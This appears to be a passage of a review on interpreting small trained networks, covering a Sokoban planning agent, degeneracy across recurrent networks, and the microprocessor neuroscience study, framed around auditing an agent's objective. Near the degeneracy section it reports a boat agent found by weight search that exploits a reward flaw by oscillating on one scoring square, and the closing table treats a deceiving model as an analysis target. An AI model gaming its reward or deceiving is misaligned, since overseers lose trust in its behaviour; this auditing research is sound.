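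Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 7, so the box has to go right from each of squares 1 to 6. The "right" channel begins with activity at square 1, where the box starts, and at square 6, the last square before the target. One extension adds squares 2 and 5, and the next adds 3 and 4, which completes the path. If the network extended the path only forwards from square 1, it would need five extensions. The real network also has weights that extend paths around corners, but they are weaker than the ones that extend paths in a straight line, so its paths tend to turn only when they have to.

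Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. If square 4 were a wall, the path from the box could not continue past square 3, and the negative value at square 4 would spread back along the path through the same extension kernels. This erases the failed fragment and lets another route form. In an example Taufeeque and colleagues followed on a 20×20 board, a path ran into a wall and the network then found a way round. When they forced the negative values near that wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it. Over 512 levels, the same change stopped the erasure in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term result is weak support for this mechanism, although those channels also use negative values for other purposes.

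Finally, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so a slightly stronger path soon suppresses the others. On a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights that carry this inhibition, both routes stayed active. Further channels then pick out the agent's next move from the remaining plan and spread it across the board, where the output stage reads it.

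### Testing the account

The researchers tested their labels by erasing what selected channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. These results show that the network relies mainly on the path channels to carry a plan from move to move, but that the other channels also contribute.

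They also edited channels at 10,000 moments of play and checked whether the agent then made the alternative move they had chosen. As in the earlier best-case test, any of the alternative moves could count.

| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-path and agent-path channels together | 88.1 |
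| Box-path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2 |
| Earlier box-direction probe | 82.5 |
| Earlier agent-direction probe | 20.7 |

The top two results are weak evidence about planning because those channels come just before the output. The comparison with the probes is more informative. The channels gave far better control of the agent's path than the probe had, but the improvement for boxes was small, with overlapping error margins. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain how a probe can predict the plan well but be poor at changing it.

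Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. An automatic procedure labelled the channels in these networks. On the original network, its labels had agreed only moderately with the researchers' (an F1 of 73.7%). Still, the similarity between the networks makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run.

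The most practical test ran the network on boards larger than the 10×10 ones (counting the outer walls) it had trained on. Its output stage accepts only that size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe. The network then solved a winding 20×20 level but failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. Activity in its path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so long paths never joined up.

This suggested a repair. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by a constant, without retraining, and the network solved the 40×40 level. The constant is 1.4 in the paper's main text but 1.2 in its appendix, according to which 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. This counts as understanding by the practical standard of Sharkey and colleagues, because the explanation showed why the network failed and how to fix it.

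The account does not yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan. Researchers could find no clear meaning for 21 channels. The mechanism may also be specific to this design, in which a grid of squares in the network matches the grid of the game. In the 2024 study, a ResNet without recurrence (3.07 million parameters) also held a readable plan (F1 84.5), but it built the plan up from layer to layer and did not improve it over successive moves. A network can therefore hold a plan without recurrence, although the recurrent network's way of building one might depend on it.

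### A plan was read, but was an objective?

The 2025 paper makes the strong claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, with the path-channel values as its learned value function. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had found no values for competing plans. The later claim rests mainly on a new interpretation of the activity that holds the plan. That activity does serve as a kind of score, because targets add positive values to paths, obstacles add negative ones, and the network selects the path with the higher value.

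To test what the score measures, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set the starting hidden state to contain both paths, each missing its last two squares. Both paths reached the target, and the network chose the longer one, which arrived with higher activity. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

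Each step costs 0.1 in training reward, so the shorter route earns about 0.6 more than the longer one, which takes six extra steps. The network doesn't seem to measure length, and usually takes short routes because short paths connect first. The researchers discovered this about what the network selects for by studying its mechanism, from which they predicted that a head start should make the longer route win. But they had to write the head start into the hidden state by hand, and the discovery concerns how the network chooses between ways of getting a box to a target. It doesn't show whether anyone could have discovered that the goal was to get boxes onto targets.

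The researchers did not have to discover the objective, because they knew the rules and the reward before they began. They chose to probe for box directions and target squares because they knew that these mattered. Every network was also rewarded for the same outcome, so there was no other objective that a method could have identified by mistake. A probe for the objective could not have been trained in the usual way, because that would have required examples with different objectives.

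Someone who did not know the game might have inferred from the weights that boxes are meant to go to targets, since some kernels begin paths at boxes and others begin them at target squares. This seems plausible and might well work in a network this small, but it is untested. It would be much harder in a system where nobody knew which of thousands of features represented the equivalent of a box.

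It is doubtful whether the network fully meets Hubinger's definition of a mesa-optimiser. The path values determine the choice between candidates, which fits part of the definition, but they are also the candidates themselves. Nobody has isolated a representation of "all boxes on targets" that the network uses. The case for a learned objective is stronger in the looser, behavioural sense, because the network gets boxes to targets on new boards and returns to that task after researchers disrupt its plan.

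### OpenAI Five and more recent agents

Attempts to read the aims of reward-trained recurrent agents date back to OpenAI Five, a much larger system that played the team video game Dota 2 with an LSTM of 4,096 units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the developers wanted to look inside the system because the intention behind many of its decisions was hard to infer, although some, such as hitting a weakened enemy, had an obvious purpose.

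In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict, from the LSTM's state, how soon a future event would happen or how much reward would follow. They trained on 34-second slices of play, so the event often came after the slice ended. In those cases, they used the small network's own prediction at the end of the slice as the correct answer for the earlier moments.

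This work did something similar to the Sokoban probes several years earlier, on a far more complicated game. But its decoders had several layers and could do more computation of their own than a linear probe can. Predicting an outcome also doesn't imply intending it, since a player may know they are about to lose.

Most of the predictors described in the Dota 2 paper did not influence the main network's training, so they did not create the information they read. (The prediction of winning had a very small influence.) In later work, training agents to make a prediction did affect what could be read from them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents in ForageWorld, an open-ended environment, and found internal representations that support memory and planning. The agents' position could be decoded if their training included an extra task of predicting it. Without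 that task, decoding fell to chance and the agents performed worse. A developer could make an agent easier to read in this way, but would have to know in advance which quantity to train it to predict.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a variety of agents that the Sokoban studies lack. The agents come from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and the study tests whether the pipeline predicts what an agent will pursue there. Many of these pipelines train an agent on one goal after another, which is a little closer to how developers build large agents. However, the predictions are based on an agent's training history, so the study does not test whether the same predictions could be made from the agent's internal state.

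## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same solution?

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more Sokoban networks from other random starting points, and all four developed path channels. But two networks with the same design and training data can both achieve low error while computing their answers differently, so a correct explanation of one may be false of the other. Researchers call the extent of this variation *solution degeneracy*. How much they find depends on the task and on whether they compare the networks' activity, their dynamics or their behaviour in new conditions.

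### Three one-unit memories

These comparisons can disagree even for memories small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a single linear unit starts each trial at s, which is +1 or −1, and has to output s after a delay. In training, the delay is always 10 steps and only the final output counts. Three networks do this perfectly:

- Hold: h(t+1) = h(t), with output h
- Flip: h(t+1) = −h(t), with output h
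- Fade: h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t), with output 2.87 h

Flip's state changes sign ten times and ends where it began. Fade's state shrinks to about 0.35 of its starting value, and the output weight scales it back up to 1. Sign-flipping is a known possibility in linear recurrent networks when training scores only the final output. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) describes a training procedure designed to exclude it.

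The networks differ when the delay changes. The correct output here is 1:

| Delay (steps) | Hold | Flip | Fade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | −1 | 0.21 |

Flip is completely wrong at 11 steps but exactly right at 20. Fade is nearly right at 11 steps and has lost most of its signal by 20. A researcher who tested only a doubled delay would never see Flip fail, because a doubled delay is always even and Flip is correct at even delays.

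Researchers can compare the networks without changing the delay by looking at their *representations*, meaning the activity that the same inputs produce. Over steps 1 to 10 of many trials, the states of Hold and Fade correlate at 0.96. The states of Hold and Flip correlate at 0, because they match on half the steps and are opposite on the other half. Larger networks have many units in no particular order, so researchers use measures that don't depend on matching individual units. SVCCA keeps each network's strongest patterns of activity, usually enough to cover about 95% of the variance, and then finds the weighted sums of those patterns that correlate best between the networks. A related measure, CKA, keeps all the patterns but gives the strong ones more weight.

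Another way is to compare *dynamics*, the rules by which the states change. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA. It expands each network's activity into more dimensions, fits a linear rule A that predicts the next step, and calculates the distance

d = min over C of |A(x) − C A(y) C⁻¹|

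where A(x) and A(y) are the two networks' rules. C can be any rotation or reflection, since two networks may follow the same rule in spaces that face different ways. For the one-unit memories, we can skip the expansion and use the rules 1, −1 and 0.9 directly. Hold is then 0.1 away from Fade and 2 away from Flip.

Hold and Fade look similar in both comparisons. That is accurate for a delay of 11 steps but misleading for a delay of 20, because the effect of a small difference between their rules builds up over time. A search for fixed points would distinguish them immediately, because every state is a fixed point in Hold but only zero is in Fade.

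### Where thousands of networks agree

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that networks find the same solution. The researchers trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, generating a sine wave at a requested frequency, and a version of Mante's task with the running total as the output. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of these 96 combinations from 30 random starting points.

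The networks' activity, compared using SVCCA, differed systematically with architecture and activation function on all three tasks. Their fixed points were much more alike. On the three-bit task, the researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting maps of the fixed points and the routes between them were very similar across architectures. On the sine-wave task, networks had one fixed point for each requested frequency, and their state circled it at about that frequency. On the version of Mante's task, networks of every architecture had an approximate line attractor.

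This agreement is fairly coarse. The plain recurrent networks kept their running total along a single slow direction, whereas the gated networks spread it over many. The arrangement of points along the line attractor also varied with the activation function. Comparing the maps required networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers left out those with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the population, but they are the networks most likely to have found a different solution. The result is therefore good evidence about what training usually produces on these tasks, but not about every network.

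Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that, on their version of Mante's task, a trained network could have a higher SVCCA similarity score with an untrained network than with another trained network that used a different activation function. The score therefore does not show whether two networks compute the same thing.

### Where they differ

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They first trained a two-neuron network, from 10,000 random initializations, to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 time units. Some of the trained networks had a stable fixed point near the target. In others, the state followed a loop that passed close to the target, or passed through the target and then decayed to zero. As with Hold, Flip and Fade, the training error measured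 the state at only one moment.

They then trained 400 plain recurrent networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. Some networks measured the two intervals along separate paths through their state space. Others used one path for both. At Ready, these networks started a countdown long enough for the longest interval in training, and when Set arrived, they moved to another point on the path. If Set comes later than it ever did in training, they reach the end of the countdown and produce Go before Set arrives.

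In another task, the networks compared the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some stored the first pulse's strength at slow points, and others stored it in an oscillation. Both kinds did well on the delays and strengths used in training. With longer delays and stronger pulses, the output of an oscillating network began to oscillate too.

Turner and colleagues simulated the networks for a long time and grouped them by how they responded to each pulse. Just four types covered 93% of the networks trained on Ready, Set and Go. Architecture affected which types were common. The most common type among networks with GRU gates occurred in none of the 400 plain networks.

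The researchers also used a classifier to predict a network's type from its activity on ordinary training trials. The classifier did better than chance, but it confused two types that differ only in what they do after the Go pulse. An auditor who recorded a model's activity only in familiar situations could have the same difficulty, although one with the weights can also run the model in unfamiliar situations.

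The results probably differ from those of the 2019 study because the tasks differ. On a version of Mante's task, Turner and colleagues also found only differences of degree. They suspect that solutions vary less if the network has to give an informative output throughout the trial, as in the 2019 tasks, than if it has to do so only at the end. The one-unit memories fit this idea. If every step counted towards the error, Flip would be wrong at step 1 and Fade would output 2.58 instead of 1, so only Hold would still be a solution.

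Steps left out of the training error are unlikely to be the whole explanation for why networks trained on the same task differ. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, trained networks of 50 units on several tasks, including logical ones such as exclusive-or, in which the output must go high if exactly one of two inputs carries a pulse. The training error covered every step of the trial, yet they report that different networks can solve the same task with different dynamics. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task and one loss function. One feature, the relative independence of the units producing a particular rhythm, largely persisted across training runs. The repeated runs were necessary to distinguish that feature from accidental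 ones.

### What makes solutions more alike

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks on four tasks to find out what controls degeneracy. The tasks were flip-flop memory, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They generally trained 50 networks per condition and stopped each at a similar error, so that differences in performance would not be mistaken for differences in solution.

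They measured degeneracy at three levels. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible, since the order of the units does not affect what a network does. For behaviour, they doubled the delay or the length of the trial and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

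| What the researchers increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

*Feature learning* is how much training changes a network's internal features, rather than relying on the random ones it started with. *Regularisation* here means a penalty that pushes the recurrent weights towards fewer independent patterns or fewer connections.

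The effect of task complexity supports what the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks leave fewer ways to succeed. Because large language models are enormous and their tasks are very hard, an optimist about transfer might suggest that they all converge on one solution, which researchers could learn about by studying any one of them.

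The experiments are far from supporting this. The networks had at most a few hundred units, and the researchers made tasks more complex mainly by adding more channels of the same kind. They also had to hold feature learning constant to isolate the effect of size. In ordinary training, a larger network often relies more on its random features, which can make its dynamics less like those of other networks trained the same way. Even if large models do converge on a shared solution, a 128-unit network trained on a different task may not share it.

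Networks with more feature learning had more similar dynamics on the training task, but their behaviour varied more on longer trials. The researchers suspect overfitting. Whatever the cause, an auditor who finds that two models work alike internally in familiar conditions has only weak evidence that they will behave alike in new ones.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

All these studies sampled the solutions that training happens to reach. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for others. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model could predict from the activity of earlier networks. On every task tested, the later networks solved the task without the fixed points and slow regions that usually hold information. Some did better than the usual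 solutions in difficult conditions not used in training.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started instead from an already trained network in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. Their method moves the weights a little in directions that barely affect the output, corrects any error this causes, and repeats. They can also steer the search towards solutions with a chosen property, such as unfamiliar dynamics.

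The researchers applied the method to 64-unit networks that had learned the three-bit memory task with the usual eight stable fixed points. During one unsteered search, the eight points disappeared. The resulting network's state kept drifting, but it stayed within one of eight separate regions and drifted mostly in directions that do not affect the output. Another network, steered towards different dynamics, gradually lost its memory over long delays. A third, steered towards different representations, recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its state. All three performed the original task with an accuracy above 99.9%.

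Sussillo and Barak's eight attractors are therefore a common solution to the three-bit task but not a necessary one. This is a problem for anyone who argues from the task alone that a network must contain attractors, but it matters little to someone who wants to know what ordinary training produces.

Huang and colleagues obtained a similar result in a transformer with 22 million parameters that classifies images. Steering changed its weights by only 1.3% and lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by less than 1%. But by CKA, the altered network was less similar to the original than a network with random weights was. They take this as a challenge to one reading of the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models converge as they grow because they are all approaching the same picture of reality. They suggest that models may instead converge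 because the training method tends to find a narrow set of solutions. In other experiments, larger networks had a greater share of directions in which the weights could move without much effect on the output.

### Easy features take up most of the activity

The low CKA score is hard to interpret because CKA gives more weight to strong patterns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that the strong patterns are often not the ones important to a network's computation.

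In their simplest experiment, a feedforward network received 32 binary inputs and had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so both were equally important to the task, and the network learned both perfectly, including on new examples. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two strongest activity patterns showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

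The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute the hard feature in more ways, so the feature's signal tends to spread over several weaker patterns. The researchers found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of architecture, training method and task reduced or reversed them.

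This could mislead a comparison of networks. Suppose one unit carries an easy feature as +5 or −5 and another carries a hard feature as +1 or −1. Output weights of 0.2 and 1 recover both features exactly. The variances are 25 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 96% of the total. SVCCA with the usual 95% cut-off would discard the hard feature before comparing the networks, so two networks that shared only the easy feature could get a perfect score.

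In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained only on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features than like other networks trained on the same hard ones. Even the weak signal in their experiments passed both the decoding and causal intervention tests. They do not conclude that researchers should stop studying representations, but they worry that researchers will test the strong signals and never notice the weak ones.

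An agent's objective could well be one of the weak signals, since it may be complicated and the agent may acquire it late in training, after learning a lot about language. This is speculation, because these experiments involved classification, not goals. If it is right, an auditor who looks for the largest patterns in a model's activity is more likely to miss the objective than one who has the labels to train a probe. In the 2024 experiment, the network's own output layer read the hard feature with a weighted sum, so a probe could have done the same.

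### What this means for transfer

Degeneracy is mainly a problem for transferring findings from one network to another. A researcher could perfectly describe a countdown in one Ready, Set and Go network and still be wrong about another network trained the same way. There is little reason to expect such a finding to hold in a language model. Coarser findings, such as the approximate line attractor in Mante's task, are better candidates for transfer because they have held across different initializations, sizes and architectures. But those networks were all small, recurrent and trained on the same task.

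Differences between networks' solutions are less of a problem for methods such as fixed-point searches, simulations of unfamiliar trials and causal interventions, because researchers apply these methods to one network at a time. Researchers discovered many of the differences with the first two. A method can still be unsuited to a particular solution. A search for stable fixed points would not explain the memory that drifts within eight regions, and Turner and colleagues had to build a new tool because their networks relied on passing through states instead of settling in them.

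Repeating an analysis on many training runs takes little compute with 128 units but an impractical amount with a large agent. An auditor may not need to meet that standard, since the question is usually about one particular model, not every model the same training could have produced. However, the image classifier example is a reason to repeat an audit after further training, even if the weights have barely changed, because a probe fitted to the old representations might no longer work.

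One of these methods is already relevant to auditing goals. Huang and colleagues applied their search to small, non-recurrent networks that steer a boat round a track in a grid world. The boat is meant to make laps, but it earns 3 points each time it enters a marked square in the clockwise direction, so it can also score by moving on and off one square. The researchers trained ten networks to make laps, then searched near each for a network that behaved differently but earned as much reward. Three of the ten searches found one that moved the boat back and forth on a single marked square, which exposed a flaw in the reward that none of the original networks had exploited. The researchers propose the search as a way to audit rewards and think it could scale to large language models. There it would help auditors find objectives that a training reward permits, but not determine which of them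 a given model has.

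## Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor, and what follows for neural networks?

A method that examines one network at a time avoids the problem of differing solutions, but it can still give a misleading account of that network. One way to check a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on an old computer processor. Although they had complete access to the processor, the methods did not show how it worked.

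### A broken radio

The study took its inspiration from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a satire in which biologists try to repair a radio with about a hundred parts. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time to see what happens. One biologist finds that the music stops without a certain long, extendable object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that the radio can play without this object but needs a piece of graphite instead. The two camps argue until a third person notices a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs.

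These biologists could sometimes fix a radio, for example by replacing a visibly burned part. But a radio can also fail because its adjustable parts have the wrong settings, which would not show in the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language, in which a diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance rather than its colour.

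Nearly everything of interest in a trained network is in its weights and biases. In Driscoll's 256-unit networks, training changes only these and leaves the units and possible connections the same. Researchers who use fixed-point analysis already have a quantitative language for describing such networks, in the update equation and its eigenvalues. Lazebnik's complaint about the lack of such a language applies better to a bare list of which units matter for which tasks.

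### A chip running three games

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had dissolved the casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring diagram computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each. Nobody played the games, which only started up and drew a few hundred frames.

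Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might add the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead towards a description like this.

The microprocessor's wiring diagram alone did not show what its circuits computed. An algorithm that groups cells by their connections sorted the transistors in one region into several types, including some that hold a value and some that mostly invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of nearby and distant circuitry.

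### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 | 45 |
| One | 186 | 5 |
| Two | 200 | 6 |
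| All three | 1,560 | 44 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors implement simple general functions such as addition. Although some were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other games, they don't specialise in Donkey Kong.

A made-up example shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose damage to one transistor makes an adder always carry a 1 out of the lowest binary digit. While starting up, Space Invaders happens to add only pairs of odd numbers, such as 3 + 5. These should produce a carry anyway, so the answer is still 8 and the game runs. Donkey Kong adds 2 + 4, which should not produce a carry. The extra carry adds 2, so the chip gets 8 instead of 6 and reads from the wrong place in memory, and the game crashes. The transistor does the same job in both games, but only Donkey Kong adds numbers that expose the damage.

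The false explanation would also pass a simple causal test. Anyone who disabled the transistor again would see Donkey Kong fail and Space Invaders run, as predicted. To expose the mistake, they would need a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as another game that adds even numbers. A successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation if the researcher chose the explanation to fit that intervention.

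Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Tasks such as MemoryPro come closer to this than a video game does, because the network receives, holds and reports an angle in separate periods. This is one reason to trust the lesion results of Driscoll and colleagues more than those from the chip. Another is that they examined which tasks failed and also how the damage changed the network's fixed points.

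### Recordings from the working chip

Other methods look for structure in recorded activity. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike", like a neuron's, and plotted each transistor's spiking rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. But the researchers knew that the five they displayed were not directly related to the pixel's brightness, and they suspect that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. A linear probe could presumably have read some information about brightness from these transistors for the same reason, which would not have helped explain what the transistors do.

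"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also examines correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs had little or no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would spike together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact. The chip's interactions are very simple, so the pattern is a poor guide to the mechanism that produces it.

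Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, to imitate recordings that average over many neurons. The regions had different rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Many researchers would take this pattern in a brain as a sign that the brain organises itself to stay near a critical point, on the border between two kinds of behaviour. That explanation is implausible for the chip, because its rhythms are by-products of computation and we can learn little from them about how information flows.

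*Granger causality* uses these averages to test for influence between regions. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if adding X's past activity improves a prediction of Y made from Y's own past. On the chip, the method correctly found that the instruction decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Telling the correct results from the incorrect ones required the circuit diagram.

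Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip needs both signals, but someone who knew only that the activity contained them would not know that the chip fetches instructions or adds numbers. The researchers also had an advantage over most neuroscientists, because they already knew what each of the 25 signals was for.

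### From the chip to the brain

The argument against the methods needs three premises:

1. These methods did not reveal how the chip works.
2. The chip is similar enough to a brain for the comparison to be fair.
3. If a method fails on a system that we understand, we should doubt its results on a similar system that we don't.

If all three are true, the same kinds of results from a brain do not show that anyone understands it, though they do not rule out that someone could. Jonas and Kording blame the current approaches, not any limit on what neuroscientists can understand.

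The methods did fail by the standard of what an engineering student knows. However, Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on using these methods naively, and they did not follow up each finding with new experiments. They also agree that booting three games used too few of the chip's functions. A team that tested a hundred short programs would probably have quickly discarded the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor.

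In reply, NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests controlling the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour is clear, then stimulating a few at a time to identify the logic gates, then moving up to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these experiments might recover the whole hierarchy. This approach seems promising for a chip, which engineers built from separable modules. But the article notes that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy, and the same doubt applies to a trained network. The units of a recurrent network are easy to understand one at a time, but it is hard to find the next level up.

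The premise about similarity is the most open to dispute. A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. Neurons also have far more inputs than transistors, and they are noisy, while the chip is deterministic. Jonas and Kording reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse. This is convincing for its lack of noise and its single type of component, but less so for lesions. Damage to 44% of the chip's transistors stopped every game, but damage to a brain often has subtler effects. NeuWrite West describes an experiment in which destroying small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae changed their swimming in varied ways. In one case, the fish swam more often after losing cells in an area that researchers had thought was important for swimming. A researcher could learn more from such graded effects than from whether a game crashes.

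Lazebnik supports the third premise by arguing that an approach that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better on a more complex one. This is a reasonable default, but other properties of the system matter too. A search for fixed points explains MemoryPro well but would probably tell us little about the 6502, because the clock and the program keep changing the chip's inputs. Failure on the chip is therefore evidence against a method only to the extent that the chip meets the method's assumptions.

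### A reanalysis of the same chip

Better methods might also have produced better results. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, tested this on the same chip for one problem, working out which transistors affect which others. They found the true answers by disturbing each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and recording what changed immediately afterwards. Then they trained a transformer to recognise causal pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip running Donkey Kong, using half of the chip's transistors for training and the other half for testing.

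The table gives each method's average precision, which is high only if the pairs the method ranks as most likely to be causal are causal. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

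The improvement is large and carried over to two games the transformer had not trained on. But the training required thousands of known answers from the same chip. Collecting those answers for a brain would mean doing many of the experiments the method is supposed to replace. A list of causal pairs also leaves out much of the engineer's account. It would show that one transistor affects another, but not that together they help to add two numbers.

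Granger causality looks much better on another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, where it scored 0.81 on Donkey Kong and chance is 0.5. The two measures differ so much because causal pairs are rare. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. A method that flagged 1,000 pairs there, including 270 causal ones, would find 90% of the causal pairs and wrongly flag only 2% of the others, but 73% of its flags would be false. An auditor searching a large model for a few components related to its objective could face the same problem.

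The effect of disabling a transistor also depended on the timing. Disabling one transistor affected many others at one moment but very few at two earlier moments. A single intervention with little effect would therefore have been weak evidence that the transistor didn't matter.

### What is different about trained networks

Researchers can see every weight in an artificial network and change any part of it, while neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. But Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip, so access alone can't make artificial networks easier to understand than the chip was. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites Gao and Ganguli's similar observation that we can simulate an artificial network completely, yet most machine-learning researchers would agree that we don't understand it.

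The best studies of small networks also improve on the chip study by using tasks that separate one operation from another and by describing the dynamics with predictive equations. The Sokoban study even meets Lazebnik's standard that an explanation should help to fix something, because its account of the network led to a working repair, while the chip study produced nothing close to that.

Jonas and Kording point out that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The Sokoban researchers had this kind of knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the methods. An auditor who doesn't know an agent's objective would have to rely more on the methods.

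An engineer could completely understand the 6502 without learning that the player in Donkey Kong is supposed to rescue someone. An auditor would want to know such a goal. The processor is the same in all three games, and the program in memory determines what counts as winning. A trained network has no such clean division between processor and program, since its weights hold both general skills and any objective it has learned.

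### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply these levels to AI, with a cash register as their simple example and deception as a harder one. MemoryAnti, the task of reporting the opposite direction, fits between the two:

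| Level | Cash register | MemoryAnti network | Model that deceives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational: what does it do, and why? | Adds prices | Reports the direction opposite to the stimulus | What function does deception serve, and when does the model deceive? |
| Algorithmic: by what steps? | Adds the last digits first and carries | Puts the opposite direction on a ring, holds it, then rotates the ring into the output | How does it represent the truth and an intention to deceive, and combine them? |
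| Implementation: in what parts? | Gears or silicon | Particular weights and units | Which layers or units hold these representations? |

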